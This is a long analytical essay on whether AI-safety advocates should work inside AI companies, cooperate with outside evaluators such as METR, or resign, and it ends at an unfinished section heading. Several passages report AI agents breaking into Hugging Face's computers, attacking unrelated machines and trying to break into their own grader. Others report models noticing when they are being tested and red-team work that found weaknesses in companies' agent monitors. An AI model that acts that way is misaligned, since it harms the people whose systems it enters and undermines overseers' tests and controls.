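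Safety research may also speed up AI development directly. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers could use that understanding to make the network more efficient. The essay adds that every leading company is aiming for AI that improves itself, and that research which doesn't support this goal rarely survives there. The last claim seems too strong, because a company may also pay for safety work to satisfy regulators or reassure customers. Still, a candidate for a safety job would do well to ask who else in the company wants her results, and for what.

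She may find it hard to give herself an honest answer. *What just happened?* describes people at AI companies who justified their alignment work by imagining what would have happened without it, and who deceived themselves about their motives. It is hard to tell which work helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, especially if "buying more time for alignment work later" counts as helping. The essay also blames the wider alignment community for letting the boundary between alignment and capabilities research wear away.

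But refusers may overestimate how much legitimacy a company would lose without them. One defender of staying points out that many employees already do work that looks like alignment research, such as training models not to flatter users or cheat on their tasks. Most of them don't think much about the dangers of AGI and wouldn't resign over them. If everyone who worries about these dangers left, a company could easily present the rest to policymakers as its alignment staff.

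Capabilities work and safety work therefore need different defences, although SURA says people doing either should quit. Someone who makes models more capable has to believe the world is better off if her employer moves faster. A safety researcher can believe the race is a disaster and her employer should never have entered it. She only has to think her work reduces the danger more than her presence adds to it, counting the engineers she helps attract and the capabilities her findings help build.

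### Access and silence

Employees of AI companies can hide a good deal without lying, which is what critics complained of in 2023. According to one person who works at an AI company, staff can now say a fair amount in public about the dangers, but an employee who causes the company trouble in an interview won't get permission to give more of them. Press offices often demand the right to edit a podcast before it comes out, and podcasters tend to agree because they hope to interview other employees. The insider calls this a repeated game and thinks the right move is to cooperate. The prospect of future dealings keeps staff discreet in this case, though it can also keep a company honest with an outside evaluator.

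Keeping quiet does particular harm when it hides what people would ideally want. In 2023, advocates were debating responsible scaling policies, in which companies set out the safeguards that more dangerous models will require. Joe Collman wanted everyone with real influence over policy to know that many people consider a halt the ideal solution, and that the only objections are about whether it is achievable. If advisers ask only for what they expect to get, officials may never learn that those advisers would prefer a halt.

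Gifts can also protect a company from criticism. The journalist Kelsey Piper disliked the idea that it is worse for a company to fund something good, such as curing diseases, than something useless, because the good work makes the company harder to criticize. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that companies capture their opposition this way, by offering people things they rightly value and getting immunity from critics in return. A cure is welcome whoever pays for it, but a safety group that takes a company's money should be able to point to criticism of the company that it has published since.

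Elmore suspects that people who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI half hope their company will win. One reader who took no position on her conclusion thought she was right to worry about influence. He suggested that people underestimate how much money and prestige affect their judgement, and that nearly everyone expects to influence others more than others influence them. They can't all be right, because the total influence people have on each other in a group equals the total they receive. A newcomer to a company of several thousand people should expect to change more than the company does. The same reader wondered whether people who join anyway could protect themselves by deciding in advance how they will evaluate their situation. Such a plan would work best if they wrote it down before receiving any shares and gave it to a friend outside the company.

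Access to AI companies doesn't always silence people. *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* quotes an insider who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. She believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says there is not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence. Since she can say this in public, she has not given up much freedom to warn people about the danger, though it is less clear whether she could criticize Anthropic's lobbying or its next release as freely.

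Outside evaluators are in a better position. They work for someone else, need not own shares in the company, and can agree by contract on what they may publish before they see anything confidential. METR did this with Anthropic, and used its right to disclose that the company had removed important evidence. But a company can decline to invite critical evaluators back. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. A finding of low risk does a lot for a company's reputation, so evaluators have good reason to protect their right to publish unwelcome findings.

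### Resignation as a warning

Mowshowitz thinks people who leave the major companies and raise the alarm obviously have an effect, and his best example is Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic. The case for quitting usually rests on publicity, but *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* adds that a resignation can also prompt people who stay to share information. Anthropic is unusually secretive about what its employees believe, but Coxon's departure prompted some of them to speak, including the one who saw a risk above 10%.

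David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major releases, resigned from the company in October 2026. He began his public explanation by admitting that warnings like his had become something of a cliché, and each resignation does make less news as more people resign. But Robinson's warning was new because, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he isn't very worried about extinction and objects to the way OpenAI handles more ordinary dangers. People who dismiss talk of extinction may still believe him, since he led the work on the safety reports.

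He could write them only because he had taken the job. A movement that values whistleblowers needs some people to take such jobs. If everyone serious about safety stayed away, as Elmore wants, the companies would eventually employ nobody who both knew enough to expose them and wanted to. Journalists and regulators would then depend on staff who had never been much concerned about the danger.

Threatening to resign may also achieve more than resigning. Rob Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire skilled people. He wants employees to object loudly inside the company, and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. He thinks this pressure matters more as AI speeds up, because there often won't be time to wait for governments to act. An employee has this influence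 only while she works there and her managers believe she might leave. Graduates who turn down job offers add to the pressure, especially if they tell the company why.

The effect of a mass resignation is less clear. The defender of staying who doubted that refusers could withdraw much legitimacy agrees that a mass resignation would be valuable as whistleblowing, but isn't sure how much it would achieve in the present political climate. Coxon and Robinson left individually, so their cases don't show what would happen if many people left together.

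*They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* suggests that the main reason to leave an AI company, ahead of publicity, is the belief that one can have more impact elsewhere. A departing researcher could work for an evaluator or advise a legislature. Elmore speaks of an exodus from the world of technology insiders into governance work, which included her own move to Washington. Resigning quietly and then doing useful work at a government institute for five years might do more good than a dramatic resignation with nothing after it, though someone with a three-year timeline wouldn't expect to have five years.

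### If the careful people leave

*Do you work at an AI lab?* urges employees to quit immediately. One person who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50% replied that worried employees should stay. They argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities research and care far less about extinction. They also thought it would be better to have worried employees there when many staff try to persuade their bosses to pause, or at least to move resources to alignment.

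This reply is a better excuse for doing capabilities work than a reason to do it. If somebody almost as good would take the job, leaving slows the company very little, but staying also does little good until the joint appeal, which may never happen. An employee who expects AI to be able to take control by 2028 is simply working on capabilities unless she can say now what event in 2027 would make her act and which colleagues would act with her.

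People who refuse to work for AI companies could also make replacements scarcer by discouraging others from entering the field. An older objection is that they would have to reach too many employers, from Google and Tencent to Sberbank and thousands of startups, but this is less convincing now that only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Safety researchers may already be hard to replace, because fewer people are trained for the work and a company under pressure might leave the post empty, so losing one could do more harm than losing an engineer.

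Buck Shlegeris, who heads the nonprofit Redwood Research, gave a more specific reason to stay in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a company in a hurry, where the leaders care little about the risk of AI pursuing its own goals but about ten employees take it seriously. These employees can't delay a release or make their colleagues' work much harder. They may still be able to install safeguards that need few resources and cause little inconvenience, and study the newest models from inside. Researchers elsewhere can help by preparing such safeguards in advance.

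The scenario already assumes that the company is irresponsible, so evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has behaved badly doesn't refute it. But the scenario doesn't justify safety advocates joining in large numbers, because the first ten people may install a monitor that catches a dangerous model, while the three-hundredth will probably add much less. They also can't do this work unless the company tolerates them, and OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in the week that Robinson resigned.

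Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the risk of AI seeking power, joined Anthropic although he accepts much of what its critics say. When he announced his move from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, he put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and said that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. His job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He thought he could still do good there, but Elmore called him a sellout.

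His choice makes sense if a model's character can affect how dangerous it becomes and he can influence that character more from inside than from outside, but little sense if a company in a race will train away any trait that loses it customers. Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, and *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* adds that people determined to get around a rule will find a way. If culture matters that much, so does who works at the company. But Robinson had a central job at OpenAI and still concluded that he should leave.

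### The damage to the fallback

Alexander's main objection to SURA is that it would take careful people out of the companies and so harm Plan C. Since he doubts that a global pause will happen, he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in worlds where the companies carry on. He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four claims: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least without a pause; that racing is evil in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help to raise awareness and win a pause. Mowshowitz replies that SURA could be a good idea even if all four were false.

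In an exchange with Habryka, Alexander said that a really good version of Plan C has a more than 90% chance of working. He reasoned that it would be much better than the world he expects, so its risk should be a little less than half of his overall 25%. That implies a success rate of about 88%, but he was making a rough guess and the difference hardly matters.

It matters more that Alexander's 90% is for a very good Plan C, which he doesn't expect to get. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of happening and succeeds nine times in ten (Alexander gave neither figure). For the overall chance of survival to be 75%, an ordinary Plan C would then have to work about 73% of the time, which is about 17 percentage points less than a very good one. Careful staff can be responsible for only part of that difference, because it also depends on how large a lead the best company has and what its leaders decide.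 A single researcher's resignation would put very little of it at risk. A movement that persuaded most careful staff to leave could eliminate much of it, and might make Plan C worse than the ordinary version.

Habryka thinks Alexander's estimate is far too optimistic. He finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously must first widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause and focus entirely on making one AI safe, which they release at the last possible moment before their rivals catch up. The plan works only if the lead is long enough for the research and the companies recognize the critical point when they reach it. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month.

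Alexander is optimistic partly because he believes AI models inherit some virtue from the human writing they learn to imitate. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. He says this would imply that a model is virtuous when it has only learned to predict text, and becomes corrupted when developers train it further by rewarding correct answers. But he accepts Alexander's picture of how Plan C could succeed, in which a series of temporary fixes keeps AI safe enough until it can do alignment research itself.

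He sees several ways for that to fail. The temporary fixes might not work even if companies apply them well. The companies might apply them badly, which he thinks is very likely unless their standards improve. Or they might solve alignment and then do something disastrous with the obedient AI. He can see how any of these could lead someone to put the chance of doom above 90%, though he isn't fully convinced.

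Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a strawman, and says Alexander admits as much deep in the post. The harm to Plan C comes from careful people leaving the companies, but the single-company pause Irving proposes would keep them there. Alexander's argument is therefore stronger against telling employees to quit than against asking their employers to pause.

Alexander does not oppose putting pressure on companies either. In *Open Thread 424*, from March 2026, he described a planned protest by StopTheRace.ai, which asked AI companies to promise to stop if every other company in the world did the same. Demis Hassabis had informally agreed to something like this for Google DeepMind. Alexander called the request reasonable, but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mostly raise awareness. An employee could support the request without resigning, if her company allowed it.

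### How likely is safety without a pause?

Most of the argument depends on how likely AI is to turn out well if the race continues. According to *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, people who expect superintelligence to go catastrophically badly under something like the present race tend to work on international coordination to stop the race, while those who think a little safety effort will probably be enough tend to work on getting through it safely.

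Someone who is sure that the race will kill everyone has no reason to help any company win it, since a rival's win couldn't be any worse, while someone who sees no danger has no reason to stop helping. Most of the people in this dispute fall between these two positions, and for them it matters whether their own company would be safer than its rivals. Its employees are badly placed to judge that, for the same reasons that their silence is hard to trust.

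Safety work inside a company can be worthwhile even if catastrophe is likely, since cutting the risk from 95% to 94% saves as many lives in expectation as cutting it from 25% to 24%. But pessimists have two reasons to refuse. They expect a pause to improve humanity's chances far more than optimists do, so they will give up more of the fallback to get one. They also usually believe that the available safety techniques would hardly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz attributes that second belief to people who reason like Eliezer Yudkowsky. These people think that alignment requires hitting a very precise target on the first attempt, and that AI systems asked to do the research will miss something essential. If they are right, Shlegeris's ten employees could install every easy safeguard on their list and still not prevent a catastrophe.

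Optimism doesn't justify every job at an AI company either. Someone who thinks Plan C will probably work has good reason to want careful safety researchers inside the companies. To defend capabilities work, she must also believe that her employer's lead will last long enough to matter and that its leaders will use it for safety. CA23 presents arguments for Anthropic's strategy, including that commercial success brings influence on policy and that Anthropic has probably led its rivals to adopt better safety practices. CA23 still concludes that the strategy is deeply flawed, and advises Anthropic's employees on how to improve the company's effect on the world.

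Outside evaluation is useful both to optimists, who want someone to check that a company's safeguards work, and to pessimists, who want evidence that could persuade governments to stop the company. Both have reason to insist on the right to publish, and to withdraw if the company revokes it. Someone who expects catastrophe by 2028 can consistently turn down a job at Anthropic, urge its engineers to resign, and still want METR to evaluate the company.

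## What have working with AI companies and walking away from them achieved?

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and report on their limitations. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises carried no legal penalties, so they are a good test of what companies do when a government asks for safety measures without requiring them.

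### What became of the companies' promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself up to the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met, and leaks and press reports didn't count.

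The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons for keeping its security arrangements secret. Some of the low scorers hardly develop models. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway. The researchers even set their automated search to look for activities since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone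 signed.

The study therefore doesn't establish how much difference the promises made. It shows that nobody can tell, because the White House set up no way to monitor the companies and much of the wording was too vague to determine what would count as keeping a commitment. An advocate who had helped negotiate that wording would have had little to hold a company to afterwards.

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). If tests showed that a model was too dangerous, Anthropic would hold it back until adequate safeguards were in place. Other leading companies soon published similar policies, which was a success for people who hoped that one careful company could influence the rest.

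Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels, and the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections without fully defining level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy specified which capabilities would require level 4. But that policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original had promised. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF, which few people outside the company probably read.

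In February 2026, Anthropic gave up the central promise of its RSP. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, said the third version abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected that Anthropic had supplemented the RSP with a weaker framework that has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

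The pledge had lasted 29 months. Amodei says Anthropic first had models of its powerful Mythos class in the month it dropped the pledge, then withheld them from general release until June while it built stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing this. So Anthropic could drop its promise when it became inconvenient, and could still show restraint without a binding one. Advocates who treated the RSP as a fixed limit on the company were mistaken, though those who treated it as a sign of what its leaders cared about were perhaps less mistaken.

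Amodei believes that setting an example works better than making promises. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, who quotes him on thezvi, likes the idea but worries that some recruits may praise a practice mainly to fit in with their new employer. The only evidence that companies respond this way is Amodei's recollection. A better test would be whether rivals adopted practices sooner when candidates had mentioned them.

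### What outside evaluators changed

As late as 2024, AI companies rarely let outsiders test a model before its release. But between mid-February and mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

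A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported finding further vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from Redwood Research. This is probably the most useful kind of cooperation for someone with a short timeline, because a company can repair a faulty monitor in weeks. But outsiders can confirm the repair only by testing the system again.

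METR has also got companies to revise what they publish. When Anthropic issued a report in February on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage human efforts, it shared an unredacted version with METR. Opus 4.6 was already on sale when METR received a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised one.

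In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that its models would automate research and development. This time METR didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. They again expected the company to change the public text. A reader of the original public version would have learned that Anthropic had reached a conclusion, but would have had much more trouble judging the evidence for it.

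It is much harder to find a release that outside evaluation changed. METR's public list of its work mentions no model that a company delayed or withdrew because of a review. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release but published the summary on 22 September, the day the model came out, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone had considered delaying it. Companies may have made changes privately. The best candidate is the delay to the Mythos models, but Amodei attributes it to Anthropic's own concern about hacking. To credit outside evaluators, we would need to know when Anthropic received their findings and what its leaders had planned before reading them.

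Reviews also take time. Anthropic's next general risk report was out by mid-August, and METR published its reviews of two sections almost ten and twelve weeks later. In between, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and it launched another two models seven weeks after that. An evaluator who takes ten weeks over a report will often be writing about models that the company has already superseded. This is a nuisance on a five-year timeline, but on a one-year timeline most of the reviews an evaluator ever completes may come too late for the releases they cover.

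METR's November investigation of how fast Anthropic is improving its models told people something they couldn't have learned from the company. In the August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR found a doubling in how fast the models improve, which is a different measure, since a company can do research faster without its models improving at the same rate. But Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' findings that Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and adds that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow the process down.

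In the statement ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own account of how it measured up to the policy. METR therefore got a public answer from a company that would otherwise have chosen when to raise the subject, but METR had no power to get anything more.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, can't delay or block a model's release, and no American statute requires companies to have models evaluated before release, according to The Next Web. Companies give CAISI early access because they expect that refusing would lead to legislation, which they see as worse.

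The White House has other powers, and in June 2026 it used export controls to shut down two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's staff flew to Washington, but both models were still offline a week after the order. According to *AI #173* on thezvi, the supposed trick was asking the model to fix faulty code, and two less restricted models could easily find the same weaknesses. The officials who ordered the shutdown seem to have misunderstood the problem, and METR's staff, who might have explained it to them, could only write reports.

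### The staff letter

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. Many of their bosses signed too, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter. According to one count quoted on thezvi, based on the published names and LinkedIn's staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google.

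Only people inside the companies could have produced this evidence. It showed that concern about automated AI research was widespread among the people doing it, including some who stood to become rich if it succeeded. It also shows how much insiders will endorse as a group. The organizers got so many signatures partly by asking for preparation instead of a slowdown, and by leaving out the worst dangers that many signatories fear.

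Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The attack may have led some people to sign the letter, but it can't fully explain the letter, which doesn't mention it and focuses on AI that automates research. Anthropic linked its support to work it had published on that subject in June. If the organizers released the date of every signature, we could see how many people had signed before the attack became public.

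The signatories asked the US government only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, but that doesn't settle their request. Their letter may have had more effect on the companies. Once Amodei had signed a statement that the world might need to buy time, he could more easily propose a way to do it.

### Amodei's essays and the embedded evaluators

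He did so on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had hardened his position because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan. Evaluators embedded in each leading company would report incidents and check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree common standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require government help. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment research.

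Anthropic could take the first of these steps by itself, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices. It gave them company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that researchers had been worried that companies could influence supposedly independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling sensitive information.

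The terms partly address that worry. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. These terms are better than the ones METR accepted for its November report, from which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. McCandlish says that project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it.

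METR is the only group with this much access. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish their findings. Readers told that independent experts have examined a model should therefore ask what kind of evaluator they were.

In early December, Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that Anthropic and OpenAI deserved credit for letting evaluators in, but that neither was providing everything the promise of "employee-like access" implied, because full access is expensive and awkward and companies have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic's published terms support him on at least one point. The company withholds architectural details that an evaluator might need to determine whether a new design had made a model's reasoning harder for humans to follow.

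Other evaluators say they need more access as models improve. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that models can recognize when they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. It wants "white-box" access, which would let evaluators study and alter what happens inside the model. Apollo expects that without this access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about keeping their models under control. Apollo has an interest in saying so because it needs access to do its job, but a test is less useful if the model behaves well only because it has noticed the test.

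On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. In it he proposed legislation and announced that Anthropic was postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help make later models more capable.

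Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how outsiders would know that the delay had happened, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will see the new one. Before the essay announced the delay, Anthropic had told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November.

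The prospectus also shows that METR's published report can't have caused the decision, because Anthropic had disclosed it ten days before METR published its alarming figures on 5 November. METR's staff had been interviewing people at the company since August, though, and something they said in private could have contributed. The embedded team might be able to settle this, because its members can ask to see old training schedules. If METR confirmed the original date and the reason for the change, the public would have outside confirmation of a slowdown at Anthropic for the first time.

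The record so far suggests that Anthropic's promises have become easier for it to keep. In 2023 it promised to stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough, whatever its rivals did. A pledge it made in June 2026 applied only if every rival slowed down too. In November it slowed down alone, but only for a few weeks and on terms it set itself. The embedded evaluators are the main exception. Anthropic gave a group it doesn't control the right to publish things that could embarrass it, and did so within five weeks of promising to.

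### What followed Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's departure from Anthropic on 8 September is the best available test of what quitting an AI company achieves. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* says that Anthropic's reputation for safety was part of what drew him there, which made it hard to dismiss him as an outsider with a grudge. He could also report what his colleagues said in private, and he claimed that executives and senior researchers are more frightened than they tell the press.

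Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was genuine, but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. An outside critic would have been unlikely to get a reply.

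Coxon's exit also did very little harm to safety work, because his job had been to make models more capable. We therefore can't use it to judge what a company loses when a good alignment researcher resigns.

Amodei's first essay appeared four days later. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, some rival chief executives supported it within 48 hours, and Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says that safety concerns went mainstream after the resignation and Amodei could expect a good reception because others had paved the way.

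The industry was already moving before Coxon resigned, so the resignation alone does not explain the shift that came within a week. Amodei had signed the staff letter in July, and he gave other reasons for hardening his position. On 26 August, METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which found that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. When Sam Altman endorsed the essay, he said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so those discussions must have begun before the resignation. The essay also probably took longer than four days to write, since it covers subjects from embedded evaluators to several levels of agreement with China.

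Commercial motives are another possibility. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and some readers saw the essay as marketing. That might explain why Amodei wanted to look responsible in September, but it explains less well why his competitors agreed with him.

Coxon said that his departure wouldn't slow the race on its own. In the posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates, he said that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible.

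Coxon's resignation can be roughly compared with an earlier one at the same company. Reporter.gr mentions a safety researcher who left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to work on poetry, warning that the world was in peril. Chief executives did not rush to call for a slowdown after he left. The two cases differ in several ways, since Coxon accused two companies of gambling with people's lives and the other man did not leave to campaign. Still, the comparison fits the idea that a resignation has most effect soon after an incident that has frightened people. If so, an employee who is thinking of leaving to raise the alarm might do well to prepare her statement and wait until the public is paying attention, provided that she isn't speeding up dangerous work in the meantime.

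Better evidence could settle some of this. If Amodei's draft was nearly finished on 7 September, Coxon can at most have affected when it came out. If the commitment to embedded evaluators first appeared in drafts written after the resignation, Coxon's influence was much greater. Minutes of OpenAI's discussions would show whether anyone there mentioned him. Polls taken in late August and mid-September could separate his effect on public opinion from the attack's. Until then, the most reasonable view is that he drew a great deal of attention to a proposal that was already being prepared, and perhaps sped it up.

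### When Access Now left the Partnership on AI

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. The Partnership began in 2016 as a forum where technology companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, would discuss good practice with researchers and campaigners. Access Now said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and thought the Partnership was moving in a different direction.

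The Partnership on AI carried on after Access Now left. Access Now had no secrets to reveal, and the companies could still point to other campaigning groups among the members. But leaving freed the time it had spent on meetings and stopped the companies from using its name, and those benefits may be reason enough for a small organization to leave.

A few months earlier, in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all stopped or restricted sales of facial recognition technology, at least to the police, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Access Now was still a member of the Partnership then, but the protests are a far more likely cause than anything that happened there. As with Coxon, a public shock seems to have mattered more than whether one critic was on the inside or the outside. We would have better evidence about the effect of leaving if several groups had left together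 and the companies had then offered them something to return.

### Terms worth insisting on

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is a good model to start from for anyone willing to cooperate only under certain conditions. Its most valuable term is the right to publish without the company's approval. Before seeing anything confidential, evaluators should also get a written list of the kinds of information the company may redact, and they should be free to say publicly when they think it has redacted more than the list allows. Without these terms, a report can end up heavily redacted, as the November report was.

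A right to publish is less useful if the findings are ready only after the model is released. Evaluators could ask to start a fixed number of weeks before a model goes on sale, or before the company starts using it widely for its own research. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, so a deadline tied only to that release would miss part of the danger. If the company won't wait for the results, the evaluators should at least be able to announce on the day of release that they haven't finished.

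An evaluator can't credibly threaten to stop working with a company if it can't afford to lose the company's money. METR takes no payment from AI companies and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive a break with Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects to the part of METR's funding that came from Open Philanthropy, because of Holden Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic. Those ties are a conflict of interest, but a less direct one than a fee from the company under review. The same article says Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture would risk losing $200 million a year by publishing something Anthropic hated.

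*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a profession of outside auditors, some of them commercial, who would check companies' claims against shared standards and have deep, secure access to private information. Shared standards would also make leaving more effective. If METR quit over a blocked report and a friendlier firm replaced it the following week, Anthropic would lose little. But if all the respected evaluators had agreed on the same minimum terms, Anthropic would have to meet those terms or explain to the public, and now to its shareholders, why no respected evaluator would do the work.

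Exit triggers are the part that advocates most often leave vague. Access Now and Coxon both left after deciding that things had gone on long enough, and no company could have known in advance what would keep them. A useful trigger names an event that both sides could recognize when it happens. For example, an evaluator might say that it will leave if the company:

- blocks a report, or redacts material outside the agreed categories;
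- refuses access that the agreement promises, and doesn't restore it within 30 days;
- releases a model before the evaluator has had the agreed time to test it, for the second time;
- weakens a safety commitment that the evaluator was there to check, without giving it notice and a chance to respond in public.

The last of these would have covered Anthropic's removal of its pledge in February 2026. An evaluator needn't leave every time a company revises a policy, since some changes are improvements and others are harmless. But if the evaluator has said in advance which commitments it considers essential, then before changing one, the company has to consider what it would lose if the evaluator left, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide under pressure whether to leave.

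Someone with a short timeline should set these limits in months or model releases. An annual review of whether cooperation is working would suit a partnership that might last twenty years. But Anthropic released three new models between 22 September and 9 November 2026, so an evaluator who waited a year to reconsider could find that the company had already made the decisions she joined to influence. She also needs a contract that lets her explain why she left. Otherwise, a confidentiality agreement could stop her from saying that she left on principle, and the company could say that her contract had simply ended.

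## Should advocates reject regulation that is too weak for the time left?

Advocates can't withdraw a poor law they helped to pass, whereas an evaluator can stop working with an AI company that breaks its terms. If AI is about to become dangerous, legislators may never pass a better law.

Defenders of weak laws argue that even a modest statute gives officials information, staff and legal powers that they can use later. Critics reply that a weak law can take the place of a strong one, because legislators who think they have dealt with AI move on to other issues, and companies can cite the law when anyone asks for more. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls. He conceded that these were "not enough", but they had "felt like all that was possible".

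### When a weak law is worth having

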